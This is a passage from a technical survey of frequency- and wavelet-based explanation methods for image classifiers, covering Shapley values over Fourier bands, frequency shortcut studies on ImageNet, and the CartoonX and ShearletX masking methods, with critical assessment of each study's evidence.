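φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

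where the sum runs over all sets S of the other bands and v(S) is the output when only the bands in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the bands in S come before i. The network must classify 2ⁿ versions of each image, which means 256 for eight bands and more than a million for twenty.

The formula gives equal total weight to every size of S. With eight bands, half of the weight in a band's value therefore goes to images that contain at most three of the other seven. Such images are much less like the training data than the faces with one missing ring, so a Shapley value largely describes how the network behaves on badly damaged pictures.

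### Shapley values for Fourier bins

De Mijolla and colleagues instead fill the frequencies absent from S with coefficients from another image drawn from the dataset, and average the network's output over many such draws. Each resulting image has a realistic amount of energy at every frequency, but it is still unlike a photograph because it might combine the broad shapes of a horse with the fine detail of a ship. A band's value therefore partly measures how well it outweighs misleading evidence from the other image.

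Averaged over a dataset, their values add up to the mean probability the network gives the correct class, minus the probability expected if labels were paired with images at random. With ten equally common classes, the probability expected from random pairing is 0.1. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on average, the values for all the frequencies add up to 0.85.

They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one adversarially. For a picture of a horse, the standard network's prediction relied on high frequencies, while the robust network's prediction depended only on low ones. A small adversarial change then caused the standard network to classify the horse as a ship, and the Shapley values attributed the mistake to high frequencies. The same contrast between the networks held on average over the dataset. It also fits the heat maps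 made by adding waves, in which adversarial training reduced errors at high frequencies.

De Mijolla and colleagues' conclusions about shape and texture are less secure, because they assume that shapes are low-frequency and textures are high-frequency. A sharp outline has components at many frequencies, including high ones, and the broad stripes of a zebra that fills the frame are a texture at fairly low frequencies. A large total for the high band therefore does not by itself show that the network used texture, although a peak at one frequency suggests a repeating pattern, as in their woven and banded examples.

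Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, divided the spectrum into eight bands and computed each band's Shapley value for a large set of ImageNet networks. They set absent bands to zero and measured the log probability of the correct class, averaged over 200 images. Vision transformers relied more on low frequencies than most convolutional networks did, though the convolutional EfficientNet family came close.

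Luo and colleagues combined each network's eight values into one score that gives more weight to lower bands, and this score correlated with robustness to noise, blur and adversarial attacks. The correlation is slightly inflated because they chose how steeply the weights fall from band to band to get the best match with robustness.

Luo and colleagues also report that networks with random weights gave flat profiles. This is a weaker control than the same test for gradients, where pooling layers produced high-frequency power even without training. An untrained network's output is unrelated to the correct label, so no band can improve its predictions much, whatever its architecture does to frequencies. Before plotting, they also subtract the smallest of the eight values from all of them and rescale the rest. The lowest-scoring band is therefore always plotted at zero, whether it slightly improved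 the network's predictions or made them worse.

### Frequencies that help and frequencies that harm

That distinction is central to *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Ren and Yan, 2022). They compute a Shapley value for each frequency component instead of for a few wide bands. They describe this as the first use of Shapley values in the frequency domain, although de Mijolla and colleagues had published one two years earlier. They set absent components to zero, always keep the constant wave, and measure the network's output for the correct class. Since they cannot try every subset, they add components in random orders and average the results.

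Components with positive values push the network towards the correct class, and those with negative values push it away. Recombining the positive components gives an image of what helped. For a goldfish, this image showed the body of the fish, mostly from low frequencies, while the negative components held its contour and other textures. For a shark it was the other way round, and the helpful components were mainly the high-frequency contour, so shape does not always mean low frequency.

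In a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, low frequencies had clearly positive values on average, and high frequencies had values near zero. On adversarial images, the high-frequency values became strongly negative. In an adversarially trained network they stayed near zero on both natural and adversarial images, so Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training achieves robustness by giving up high-frequency information. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) offers related evidence from filtered adversarial images. The gap between accuracy on natural and adversarial images widened as more high frequencies were included, and in convolutional networks the attack's effect came from the middle and high frequencies.

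Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the standard network uses high frequencies on clean images. They conclude from the near-zero average that it barely does, then refer to the high frequencies' "remarkable positive impact" in the same graph. The average can't show which is right, because positive and negative values cancel. They also found that at every frequency at least a tenth of the components had strongly positive values and at least a tenth had strongly negative ones, where "strongly" meant more than 20 percent of the largest value at that frequency. But even if the true values at some high frequency were all zero, errors from the random sampling of orders would scatter the estimates on both sides of zero and meet the same criterion.

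Chen and colleagues found better evidence that the signs are meaningful. When they restricted an adversarial change to the helpful components, the network made almost as many errors as under the full attack. Restricting the change to the harmful components had a much smaller effect.

With the adversarial training method TRADES, adding the harmful components of some training images to other images of the same class raised accuracy under attack from 51.2 to 52.6 percent. Suppressing high frequencies instead lowered it to 50.7 percent. The gain is small, but sorting components by their effect worked better here than sorting them by frequency.

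### Frequency maps for a whole class

A Shapley value divides up one output, so it does not show whether a few frequencies would be enough on their own. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested this for whole classes on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For a class such as "zebra", they started by deleting one frequency from all the zebra images and recording how much the network's loss rose. They repeated this for every frequency, ranked the frequencies by the rise, and kept the top 5 percent. The result is a dominant frequency map, a mask with 1 at the frequencies to keep and 0 elsewhere.

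Wang and colleagues then apply the zebra mask to test images of all ten classes. The true positive rate is the share of filtered zebra images that the network still classifies as zebras, and the false positive rate is the share of other filtered images that it classifies as zebras. They identify a frequency shortcut when both rates are high compared with those of other classes. They reason that the network then responds to these frequencies regardless of which object they come from.

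A standard ResNet-18 classified 80 percent of filtered zebra images correctly and mislabelled 12 percent of the other images as zebras. For container ships the rates were 54 and 19 percent, so the model was counted as having a shortcut for both classes. It also recognised 80 percent of Siamese cats, but this did not count as a shortcut because the false positive rate was only 4 percent. A ResNet-50 had shortcuts for airliners and container ships, and VGG16 had one for container ships. After training on images repainted in artistic styles, the ResNet-18 lost its zebra shortcut but gained one for Siamese cats, which Wang and colleagues attribute to shape.

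The shortcuts that the network learned depended on the training data. Zebra images contain more energy at middle and high frequencies than images of the other nine classes, and the network learned to pick out zebras early in training. In an experiment with artificial images, the network first learned the class confined to a single frequency band, even when that band was the highest. This counts against the view that networks always learn low frequencies first.

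However, requiring a high false positive rate is risky. An image that has lost 95 percent of its frequencies looks like nothing in the training set, and a network may assign most such images to one class. That class would then have high true and false positive rates even without a shortcut. For the network trained on repainted images, the Siamese cat mask gave a true positive rate of 98 percent and a false positive rate of 55 percent. With ten classes of equal size, only about one in six of its "Siamese cat" answers was correct, not far above the one in ten expected from guessing. For the standard network with the zebra mask, more than two in five "zebra" answers were correct. This is good evidence that the kept frequencies identify zebras, but the cat result could mostly reflect a default class. Testing masks with randomly chosen frequencies would help to distinguish a default class from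 a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on images filtered with the masks they had computed for the network trained on repainted images. The transformer correctly classified 82 percent of the filtered Siamese cats and 92 percent of the filtered container ships, and they conclude that shortcuts transfer between networks. The ship result does not support this conclusion, because the original network had no ship shortcut to transfer. It correctly classified only 6 percent of the filtered ships.

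### When a network fails on filtered images

Success on a filtered image is more informative than failure. If a network recognizes zebras from 5 percent of the frequencies in their images, with few false alarms, those frequencies must be sufficient, however odd the images look. If it fails, the cause may be either the missing frequencies or the images' strange appearance.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that a network does not always fail on images unlike those it was trained on. They added fine detail to CIFAR-10 images and trained two networks, one with detail that differed between classes and one with detail that was the same for all classes. They then tested both on images containing only the frequencies beyond distance 16. The first network reached 30.4 percent accuracy, while the second and the standard network described earlier did no better than guessing. So a network can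 learn to recognise some images from the highest frequencies alone, provided the detail in its training images is informative. The standard network's failure is therefore at least some evidence that it had learned little from those frequencies.

Luo and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training new networks on parts of the spectrum. They used STL-10, another small photograph collection, and replaced the unwanted frequencies with those of randomly chosen images. Networks given only high frequencies did well on the training images but poorly on new ones, while networks given only low frequencies generalised better. Retraining shows what information a band contains but not what the original network relied on, because each band gets its own network.

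### Searching for frequencies that work together

The dominant frequency maps are computed by removing one frequency at a time, so they underrate redundant frequencies. If two frequencies carry the same evidence, deleting either one hardly changes the loss, and both rank low. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore search for sets of frequencies that work well together.

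Their search for ImageNet has six stages. The first divides the spectrum into large squares, keeps a random 60 percent of them, and measures the network's loss for each class on training images filtered to those squares. It repeats this for 500 random selections and keeps the best ones for each class. Each later stage cuts the remaining area into smaller squares and again keeps 60 percent, so that about 5 percent of the frequencies remain after the sixth. One run on all 1,000 classes took about 220 hours on a single graphics processor. They estimate that the method based on single removals would take 8,500 hours.

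The table shows how many test images a ResNet-18 recognised on ImageNet-10, first from the full images and then from the 5 percent of frequencies that each method selected. It omits the class "wagon" because the network recognised none of that class's images from the frequencies selected by either method.

| Class | Full images | Single removals | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 96% | 8% | 88% |
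| Hummingbird | 94% | 40% | 52% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| Ox | 92% | 2% | 90% |
| Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 26% |
| Frog | 84% | 14% | 78% |
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 70% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 76% |
| Trailer truck | 96% | 6% | 50% |

The differences for airliner, ox and frog are very large. With a better selection, the network could recognise an ox almost perfectly from 5 percent of the frequencies, although the earlier results suggested it could not. A low rate in the 2023 results is therefore weak evidence that no small sufficient set exists. The selected set is also not unique. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 found different frequencies for the same class, although the filtered images looked alike.

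The new study counts a class as a shortcut class when its true positive rate on filtered images exceeds a threshold, and it no longer uses the false positive rate. With a threshold of 50 percent, 22 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes qualified for a ResNet-18, 33 for a ResNet-50, 54 for a vision transformer and 142 for CCT, a transformer that includes convolutions. With a threshold of 90 percent, between one and three classes qualified for each network. The counts also depend on how much of the spectrum remains. When the search stopped with 22 percent of the frequencies remaining, 642 classes passed the 50 percent threshold for the ResNet-18, but the filtered images looked almost the same as the originals, so the term "shortcut" hardly applies to those classes.

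Without the false positive rate, a default answer is even harder to rule out. The search picks the masks, out of thousands, that make the network most confident in a class, so it would favour a mask that made every image look like an ox. The class "window screen" may be an example of this problem. The ResNet-18 recognised 66 percent of the full images and 94 percent of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies mainly on the selected frequencies. But an image rebuilt from a small set of waves often shows a regular grating, which resembles a window screen whatever the original picture contained. Applying the mask to images of other classes would show which explanation is right.

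### Shortcuts and new kinds of images

To test whether shortcuts harm generalisation, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT for their 2023 study. This test set contains drawings, paintings, sculptures, toys and similar images, in ten classes that each correspond to one in ImageNet-10. Horses are paired with zebras, so classifying a horse as a zebra counts as correct. The standard ResNet-18 was correct on 3 percent of horses, compared with an average of 37 percent across all classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relied on stripes and so failed to learn the animal's shape.

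The comparison does not support this well. A network that does not label horses as zebras has arguably learned the right thing. The rate was also low for a network that had shown no zebra shortcut on the filtered images. That network, trained on repainted images, recognised only 6 percent of filtered zebras, yet it labelled none of the horses as zebras.

Shortcuts could also inflate a network's score on new images that happen to contain the same frequencies. According to the 2023 study, this is why tabby cats, which stand in for Siamese cats, and fishing vessels, which stand in for container ships, both scored above average. Fishing vessels did so in five of six networks, but tabby cats did so in only one, by less than half a percentage point. That network had the Siamese cat shortcut, which fits the explanation, but the margin is too small to be strong evidence.

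In the 2025 study, which compared many more classes, shortcut classes did better than others on the original ImageNet test images, on a newly collected version of them, on images with noise, blur or artificial weather, and under a simple adversarial attack. They did worse on ImageNet-R, which consists of cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions, and about equally well on sketches. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to texture, which is preserved in the first group of tests but largely missing or altered in renditions and sketches.

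CCT had the most shortcut classes of the four networks and was also the most robust to the adversarial attack. It reached 57.7 percent accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 48.9 percent for a ResNet-50 that was nearly as accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues therefore no longer treat every shortcut as harmful. They suggest that a shortcut does harm when it stops a network from learning other features, and that CCT had learned other features as well as its shortcuts.

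They go further and call shortcut learning an explicit cause of the texture bias in ImageNet networks, but they compare different classes. Classes with a distinctive, uniform texture may simply be easier to recognise in photographs, with or without filtering, and harder to recognise in a cartoon that leaves the texture out. That would produce the same pattern even if the network used all the frequencies. A stronger test would train two networks on the same classes, discourage one from relying on the selected frequencies, and compare how well each recognises the cartoons.

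## CartoonX and ShearletX: masks that keep only what the classifier needs

The searches for frequency shortcuts kept or deleted each wave across the whole picture, but a mask over wavelet coefficients can keep fine detail in one corner of a photograph and drop it elsewhere. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced CartoonX, which uses such masks. It looks for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough for the classifier to give the same answer, then displays that set as a simplified grey picture. The same group's later method, ShearletX, uses shearlets, which are elongated ripples that follow edges more closely than wavelets.

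### The rate-distortion objective

A useful mask should leave the classifier's output almost unchanged and keep as little of the image as possible. A mask that keeps everything meets the first demand perfectly and fails the second. Rate-distortion explanation, a framework that Macdonald and colleagues introduced in 2019 for masks over pixels, combines the two demands into one number to minimise:

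E[d(Φ(x), Φ(y))] + λ‖s‖₁, where y = W⁻¹(s ⊙ h + (1 − s) ⊙ v)

Here x is the image, h its wavelet coefficients, Φ the classifier and W⁻¹ the inverse wavelet transform. The mask s has one value between 0 and 1 for each coefficient, v is a list of random replacement values, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A mask value of 1 keeps the coefficient, 0 replaces it with the random value, and ½ mixes the two equally. The distortion d measures how far the classifier's output for the altered image y is from its output for the original, and E averages this over many random replacements. The l1 norm ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets the penalty for keeping a coefficient. The term "rate-distortion" comes from data compression, where engineers trade the amount of data they store (the rate) against the damage to the signal (the distortion).

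Macdonald and colleagues' strict version of the problem allows only mask values of 0 and 1. Nobody can solve it efficiently for an image of realistic size, so researchers allow values between 0 and 1 and optimize the mask with gradient descent.

The capped stripe detector from the beginning, whose score cannot exceed 1, illustrates the trade-off. The image (5, 3, 5, 3) has two fine Haar coefficients, both √2, and only these affect the detector. Suppose deleted coefficients become zero, d is the squared change in the score, and λ is 0.4. With mask values s₁ and s₂ on the fine coefficients, the score is 2(s₁ + s₂) up to the cap. The objective is lowest when s₁ + s₂ = 0.45 and the other two mask values are zero. The score then drops from 1 to 0.9, and the objective is 0.19, the sum of a distortion of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. The objective would be 1.6 if the mask kept all four coefficients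 and 1 if it kept none.

### From photograph to grey picture

Kolek and colleagues resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and decomposed it into five scales with the Daubechies 3 wavelet. Each mask value controls the same coefficient in all three colour channels. Every mask value starts at 1. In each of 2,000 steps, the algorithm draws 64 sets of random coefficients, mixes them with the image's own according to the current mask, and turns the results back into pixels. The classifier processes these 64 noisy images, and gradient descent adjusts the mask to lower the objective.

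The noise at each scale has the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph's coefficients at that scale. Coarse coefficients in photographs are usually far larger than fine ones, so noise of a single strength would either hide the fine detail or barely change the coarse structure. In the examples Kolek and colleagues show, replacing deleted coefficients with noise matched to each scale gave much more meaningful pictures than replacing them with zero.

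To display the final mask, the group converts the photograph to greyscale, multiplies its wavelet coefficients by the mask values, and inverts the transform. During the optimisation, the classifier never receives this greyscale picture, only coloured images in which noise replaces the masked-out coefficients. The objective therefore only establishes that the kept coefficients suffice in colour and surrounded by noise, although the group describes the greyscale picture as sufficient for the decision. Running the classifier on that picture would be an easy additional check.

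Four ways of measuring distortion gave similar pictures, and so did most mother wavelets, although Haar produced large square blocks. The value of λ matters more, since a λ of zero returns the whole greyscale photograph and a very high one removes almost everything. Hege and colleagues advise only that a good λ should delete neither too little nor too much, so users must judge by eye. CartoonX was less sensitive to λ than the pixel version, but a user who tries several values and keeps the most convincing picture may just be choosing the explanation they expected.

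The optimisation is slow. With 16 noise samples per step instead of 64, CartoonX took 45.10 seconds for one image on the small network MobileNetV3, while integrated gradients took 0.48 seconds. Even at this reduced setting, the network processes 32,000 noisy images. The pixel version took 34.09 seconds, so most of the time goes into running the network repeatedly, not into the wavelet transform. Kolek and colleagues call CartoonX model-agnostic, but it needs the classifier's gradients, so it works only for differentiable models.

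### Why surviving detail matters more than surviving blur

Keeping any coefficient adds the same penalty, but coefficients cover areas of very different sizes. With five Haar scales, one coefficient sets the average brightness of a 32-by-32 block of pixels, and another 1,023 describe the detail in that block, 768 of them at the finest scale. (Daubechies wavelets overlap, so the counts differ slightly.) Keeping a blurred version of the block therefore adds about a thousandth of the penalty for keeping a sharp one.

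Fine detail takes many coefficients to represent, so it should survive only where removing it would change the classifier's output. Blurred regions need so few that their survival is little evidence that the classifier uses them. In one example, a photograph classified as "sports car" also contains dogs and another car. CartoonX kept the sports car sharp and blurred the rest, which shows that the network could recognise the sports car without the details of the other objects.

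However, the picture may not show everything the mask keeps. It shows each mask value multiplied by the photograph's coefficient, so a coefficient near zero is not visible even when its mask value is 1. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, warn that a black region may still be relevant if it was already black in the original.

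The same problem affects smooth regions. Suppose a network needs a clear sky to recognise an airliner. The mask must then retain hundreds of near-zero fine coefficients in each block, because noise would otherwise replace them. In the grey picture, this sky looks exactly like one whose fine coefficients the mask has dropped. The group found a related effect when they masked Fourier coefficients for an audio classifier. Many frequencies counted as important although the recording had almost no energy there, which suggests that the classifier relied on their absence. For images, displaying the mask values scale by scale would reveal this reliance.

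### One sufficient set among many

Detail that the mask removes may still have influenced the original prediction. For the stripe detector, where either fine coefficient is enough, the mask values (0.45, 0), (0, 0.45) and (0.225, 0.225) all give the same objective value. Gradient descent from a mask of ones lowers both values equally and ends at 0.225 each, so the explanation shows only faint stripes across the whole image.

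Kolek and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique, but do not always interpret their pictures accordingly. For a photograph of a snail, the pixel mask kept parts of the shell and the head, while CartoonX kept the shell without the head. They present this as a disagreement about whether the head is relevant. Both masks could be right, because the classifier might recognise a snail from the shell alone and still use the head when it is visible. To show that the head is unnecessary in the full photograph, they would have to remove only the head.

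For the same reason, mask values are not shares of the class score. Kolek and colleagues stress that, unlike integrated gradients or Shapley values, they do not add up to the output, and that the method looks for a set of features instead of measuring individual contributions. A coefficient with a mask value of 0.5 did not necessarily supply half as much evidence as one with a value of 1.

Fitting several masks would give a fuller answer. One could start the descent from different random masks, or fit a second mask that excludes every coefficient used in the first. If the second mask also preserved the prediction, the classifier would have at least two separate sources of evidence. But each extra mask adds to an already long computation.

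### The test on 100 photographs

In the main quantitative test of CartoonX, Kolek and colleagues computed explanations for 100 random ImageNet photographs and ranked the coefficients in each by relevance. They kept the top-ranked coefficients, replaced the rest with noise, and measured the distortion, which is how far the class probabilities moved. As they kept more coefficients, distortion at first fell fastest for CartoonX. When they instead replaced the most relevant coefficients first, CartoonX produced the sharpest early rise in distortion. Across all values of λ they tried, the wavelet masks were sparser than the pixel masks and changed the output less.

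These results show that the optimisation works, but the first test favours CartoonX because it minimises almost exactly the quantity that the test measures, under the same kind of noise. The other methods, such as integrated gradients, do not optimise for anything similar. The curves also compare wavelet coefficients with pixels, and keeping 1 percent of the coefficients is not equivalent to keeping 1 percent of the pixels.

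Kolek and colleagues partly address the second problem with a random ranking in each basis. Random wavelet coefficients preserved the classifier's output no more efficiently than random pixels. But a random selection will miss most of the few large coefficients that hold most of a photograph's energy. The natural control is image compression, to which they compare CartoonX. Keeping the largest wavelet coefficients preserves a recognisable image without using the classifier. Comparing CartoonX with this ranking would show how much of its efficiency comes from information about what the classifier uses.

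### Shearlets and edges

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues wrote in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) that CartoonX produces blurry areas that are hard to interpret and lacks a clear advantage over smooth pixel masks, which the original CartoonX paper had not compared it with. Smooth pixel masks, developed by Fong and colleagues, keep or delete image regions with soft boundaries. They locate an object well but cannot separate two patterns in the same place, such as the strings of a harp and the child behind them.

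Shearlets suit such cases because they are long and thin. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) describes how they vary in orientation and become more elongated at finer scales, which lets them capture edges along curves efficiently. A shearlet of width a is about √a long, while a wavelet is about as long as it is wide. Tracing an edge of length 1 at width 1/64 therefore takes about 64 wavelets but only about 8 shearlets, each 1/8 long. The square-root length suits curved edges because a gentle curve departs from a straight line roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. Over a length of 1/8, it drifts by about 1/64 and stays within the shearlet.

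The drawback of shearlets is their redundancy. The wavelet transform of a 256-by-256 image has as many coefficients as the image has pixels, but the digital shearlet transform in ShearletX has 49 times as many. A few shearlets can represent an edge, but to find them the optimisation has to adjust more than three million mask values.

### A penalty for visible blur

ShearletX maximises

E[Φ_c(y)] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖S⁻¹(m ⊙ S(x))‖₁

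where S is the shearlet transform, m the mask, and Φ_c(y) the probability of the predicted class for the noise-filled image y. The last term is new. It adds up the absolute pixel values of the masked picture, so brightness costs something wherever it appears. A coefficient that spreads a grey haze over 1,024 pixels is cheap under the mask penalty but expensive under this one.

Because of the spatial penalty, a smooth area should survive in ShearletX only if the classifier needs it, whereas in CartoonX a surviving smooth area means little. Kolek and colleagues show a frog that stays green and a foxhound whose head stays brown, which they take as evidence that these colours mattered. However, the penalty is zero for black and high for white, so it suppresses evidence from a bright object more than equally useful evidence from a dark one.

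ShearletX also treats conflicting evidence differently from CartoonX. If a network gives "sports car" a probability of 0.6 because dogs in the picture make "dog" plausible too, deleting the dogs might raise the probability to 0.9. CartoonX normally counts that rise as distortion, but ShearletX rewards it. The ShearletX mask therefore shows what supports the class and can leave out features that lowered its probability. Kolek and colleagues had tried a similar objective in CartoonX and noticed no significant difference, so the change may matter mostly for uncertain predictions.

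They also applied the new objective to wavelet coefficients, a method they called WaveletX, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the shearlets. Setting λ₂ to zero gives the objective they used for CartoonX in this comparison. In their example pictures, WaveletX removes the haze that CartoonX leaves, so the penalty alone accounts for that improvement. Edges are sharper in ShearletX's pictures than in WaveletX's. This is a sensible control, but the evidence for the penalty is limited to a few pictures because the later comparison on 500 photographs did not include CartoonX. WaveletX and ShearletX also differ in λ₂ (10 for WaveletX, 2 for ShearletX) as well as in basis.

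### Masks and invented edges

An unconstrained pixel mask can create shapes that are not in the original image. For example, deleting individual pixels can form the outline of a barn where there is no barn, and the classifier may then respond to that outline. Fong and Vedaldi noticed such artefacts in 2017, and researchers responded by forcing pixel masks to be smooth.

Kolek and colleagues use a theorem to show that shearlet masks do not need this restriction, because reducing an image's shearlet coefficients cannot create an edge where the image had none. As the scale becomes finer, coefficients aligned with an edge shrink slowly, while those in a smooth place shrink very fast. Multiplying coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them shrink more slowly, so a smooth place stays smooth. The proof assumes that the masked image has exactly the masked coefficients. That is true in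 an orthonormal basis but not in general for a redundant system such as shearlets, so the proof needs another step even if the conclusion is correct.

A second theorem makes the same claim for wavelets, but it can hold only if the mother wavelet is smooth enough. For example, deleting the fine Haar coefficients of the ramp (1, 2, 3, 4) gives (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5), so the middle two pixels now differ by 2 instead of 1. On a continuous ramp, the same operation produces a staircase with real edges. This is also why Haar masks in CartoonX looked like blocks.

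Both theorems concern continuous images, which have detail at arbitrarily fine scales. A digital photograph has no detail finer than a pixel, so whether a change in brightness counts as an edge depends on a threshold. Masking can raise a faint gradient above that threshold, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

Even if a mask were guaranteed to add no new edges, it could still create new objects. A cluttered photograph contains edges in every direction, and a mask can keep those that happen to form a particular shape. For example, MobileNetV3 misclassified a photograph of clothes hangers as a crab, and Kolek and colleagues say that ShearletX reveals the crab the classifier detected. They may be right, but the optimisation searches for whatever raises the crab probability, so it could also have assembled a crab from parts that the network had not combined in the full photograph.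 The same doubt applies to the diaper, Egyptian cat and screw pictures from CartoonX.

### Two scores for masks

Kolek and colleagues propose two measures for comparing masks. The conciseness-preciseness score is

CP = retained class probability / retained image information

Both quantities are the masked image's value divided by the original's. If masking lowers the class probability from 0.8 to 0.72 and leaves 10 percent of the information, the score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Two of the three measures of information use the coefficients of each method's own representation. One is the exponential of the entropy of the coefficients' energies, which is roughly the number of coefficients that carry most of the energy, and the other is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The third measure is the sum of absolute pixel values for every method.

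The ratio can be high even for a poor explanation. A mask that keeps a fifth of the class probability and 1 percent of the information scores 20, more than twice the score of the mask above, although it no longer preserves the decision it was supposed to explain. The score therefore needs to be reported with the retained probability.

The hallucination score is the number of edge pixels in the masked picture that were not edges in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. If a photograph has 5,000 edge pixels and the mask adds 50, the score is 0.01. At around this level, few artificial edges are visible. The score measures the artefact that the theorems address, but it cannot detect a new object made from edges already in the original.

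### The comparison on 500 photographs

Kolek and colleagues computed four kinds of masks for 500 random ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18. Pixel masks without a smoothness requirement had extremely high hallucination scores, while smooth pixel masks, which had to cover 20 percent of the image, had almost no hallucinated edges. The newer methods, ShearletX and WaveletX, created moderately more edges on average than the smooth pixel masks but far fewer than the unrestricted ones.

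ShearletX scored higher on conciseness-preciseness than smooth pixel masks and WaveletX under all three definitions of information. Unrestricted pixel masks scored even higher under the entropy definition, but Kolek and colleagues disqualify them because of their artificial edges. ShearletX also outscored smooth pixel masks when those masks covered 5 or 10 percent of the image, and when the classifier was MobileNetV3.

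ShearletX optimises several parts of the score directly. Its spatial penalty is the sum of absolute pixel values in the masked image, the same quantity that the third definition uses in its denominator. Smooth pixel masks instead fill a fixed area, even if the classifier needs less. The result is good evidence that ShearletX can preserve a prediction with less visible content, but it does not establish that this content is closer to what the network used on the full image. WaveletX has the same kind of penalty and still scored lower than ShearletX, so shearlets probably contribute to the higher score, allowing for the different penalty weights.

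Kolek and colleagues report that ShearletX is about five times slower than smooth pixel masks and WaveletX. On MobileNetV3, ShearletX took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for smooth pixel masks and 8 for WaveletX, so the gap to WaveletX is nearer sevenfold. WaveletX is much faster than you would expect from the original CartoonX time because it uses 300 optimisation steps instead of 2,000.

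A user who only wants to know which object mattered can use a smooth pixel mask, which is faster and rarely creates artificial edges. ShearletX is more useful when relevant and irrelevant patterns overlap. In the harp photograph, it kept the harp and removed the child, which shows that the network could recognise the instrument without a player.

### Noise or inpainting

Both CartoonX and ShearletX replace deleted coefficients with noise, so the classifier receives images unlike any photograph. The alternative is inpainting, in which a second neural network fills the gaps with plausible content. In their chapter on the framework, Kolek and colleagues make the case for inpainting by arguing that a classifier's behaviour on unnatural inputs may be arbitrary, so a mask fitted to that behaviour may not explain how it handles real photographs. They did use an inpainting network for the audio classifier.

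For images, Kolek and colleagues preferred noise to inpainting because an inpainting network can supply the evidence that the mask leaves out. For example, if a mask shows only a traffic light, a network that has learned that cars often appear near traffic lights may paint in a car. The classifier then outputs "car", and the traffic light appears sufficient for that label. A reader could not tell whether a missing region was irrelevant to the classifier or just easy for the inpainting network to fill in. The ShearletX paper gives the same reason.

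The objection to inpainting is convincing because these methods look for coefficients that are sufficient on their own, so nothing else should add evidence for the class. A prediction that survives strong noise is also fairly persuasive evidence of sufficiency, for the same reason that success on a heavily filtered image is more informative than failure. Unnatural inputs are a bigger problem when judging whether all the kept details are necessary. A network may need extra edges to recognise an object through noise, and the mask will then keep details that the network would not need in a clean picture.

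Matched noise can also hide a classifier's reliance on texture. A classifier might output "gravel" whenever the total energy of the fine wavelet coefficients is high enough. If gravel fills the photograph, noise with the same standard deviation at each scale has almost the same fine-scale energy. The classifier would still output "gravel" after the mask had deleted everything, so CartoonX would return a black picture for a decision based entirely on fine texture. Real networks probably depend on more than the amount of energy, but to the extent that they use it, the noise replaces what the mask deletes. In this respect, the noise resembles the inpainting network that Kolek and colleagues wanted to avoid.

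ShearletX may be more exposed to this problem with directional textures, because its noise matches each orientation as well as each scale. Replacing the coefficients with zero would reveal the gravel classifier's reliance on fine-scale energy, but zeros gave less meaningful pictures in CartoonX. Running both versions therefore helps when a user suspects that a network relies on texture. If the mask must keep fine coefficients when the replacement is zero but not when it is matched noise, the classifier probably uses the amount of fine detail and not its arrangement.

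### Wavelet masks in later work

Later researchers have mostly applied these masks to other problems or borrowed part of the idea. *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) uses CartoonX to explain a medical classifier. The difference between sufficient and necessary matters here, because a doctor could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored a lesion the mask left out. *FLEXtime* (2024) optimises a similar objective for time series, with a mask over components of the signal.

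*RW-Net* (2025) adapts CartoonX to point cloud classification, where each object is a set of points in space. CartoonX fits its mask to a fixed classifier, whereas RW-Net builds the masking into a classifier trained from scratch. The mask therefore affects what the network learns, so it no longer explains an existing network.

Sparse masks have also been applied to image regions again. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) introduces WaFR, which divides very large images into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. It hides random groups of patches and uses the resulting class scores to estimate how much each patch contributes. Four levels of Haar wavelets describe the pattern of contributions across the grid. WaFR runs the classifier 1,024 times, compared with the 32,000 noisy images used in the faster CartoonX setting. But because its wavelets represent the heatmap rather than the photograph, WaFR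 does not show whether the classifier used coarse shape or fine texture within a patch. Sparsity also gives many patches the same value, often zero, so WaFR needs a second estimate to rank them. Most ShearletX mask values similarly end up near 0 or 1, which gives no useful ranking of the features.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for sufficient sets with soft masks over pixels. In a test that removes the most relevant pixels first, where a lower score is better, its method SEAMS scored 4.68 lower than smooth pixel masks on average but 12.33 higher than another method, iGOS++. Kasmi and colleagues use wavelets, but they compute attributions from the classifier's gradient with respect to the wavelet coefficients instead of searching for a mask.

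## Scoring wavelet coefficients by perturbation and by gradient

A CartoonX or ShearletX mask shows one set of wavelet coefficients that is enough for the classifier's answer, but it does not measure how strongly each coefficient affects the output. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM) to measure this. WCAM applies thousands of masks to an image's wavelet transform, runs the classifier on each result, and works out how much of the variation in the class probability comes from each region of the transform. It needs only the classifier's outputs. WAM, a later method with the same first author, uses gradients instead and takes far less computation.

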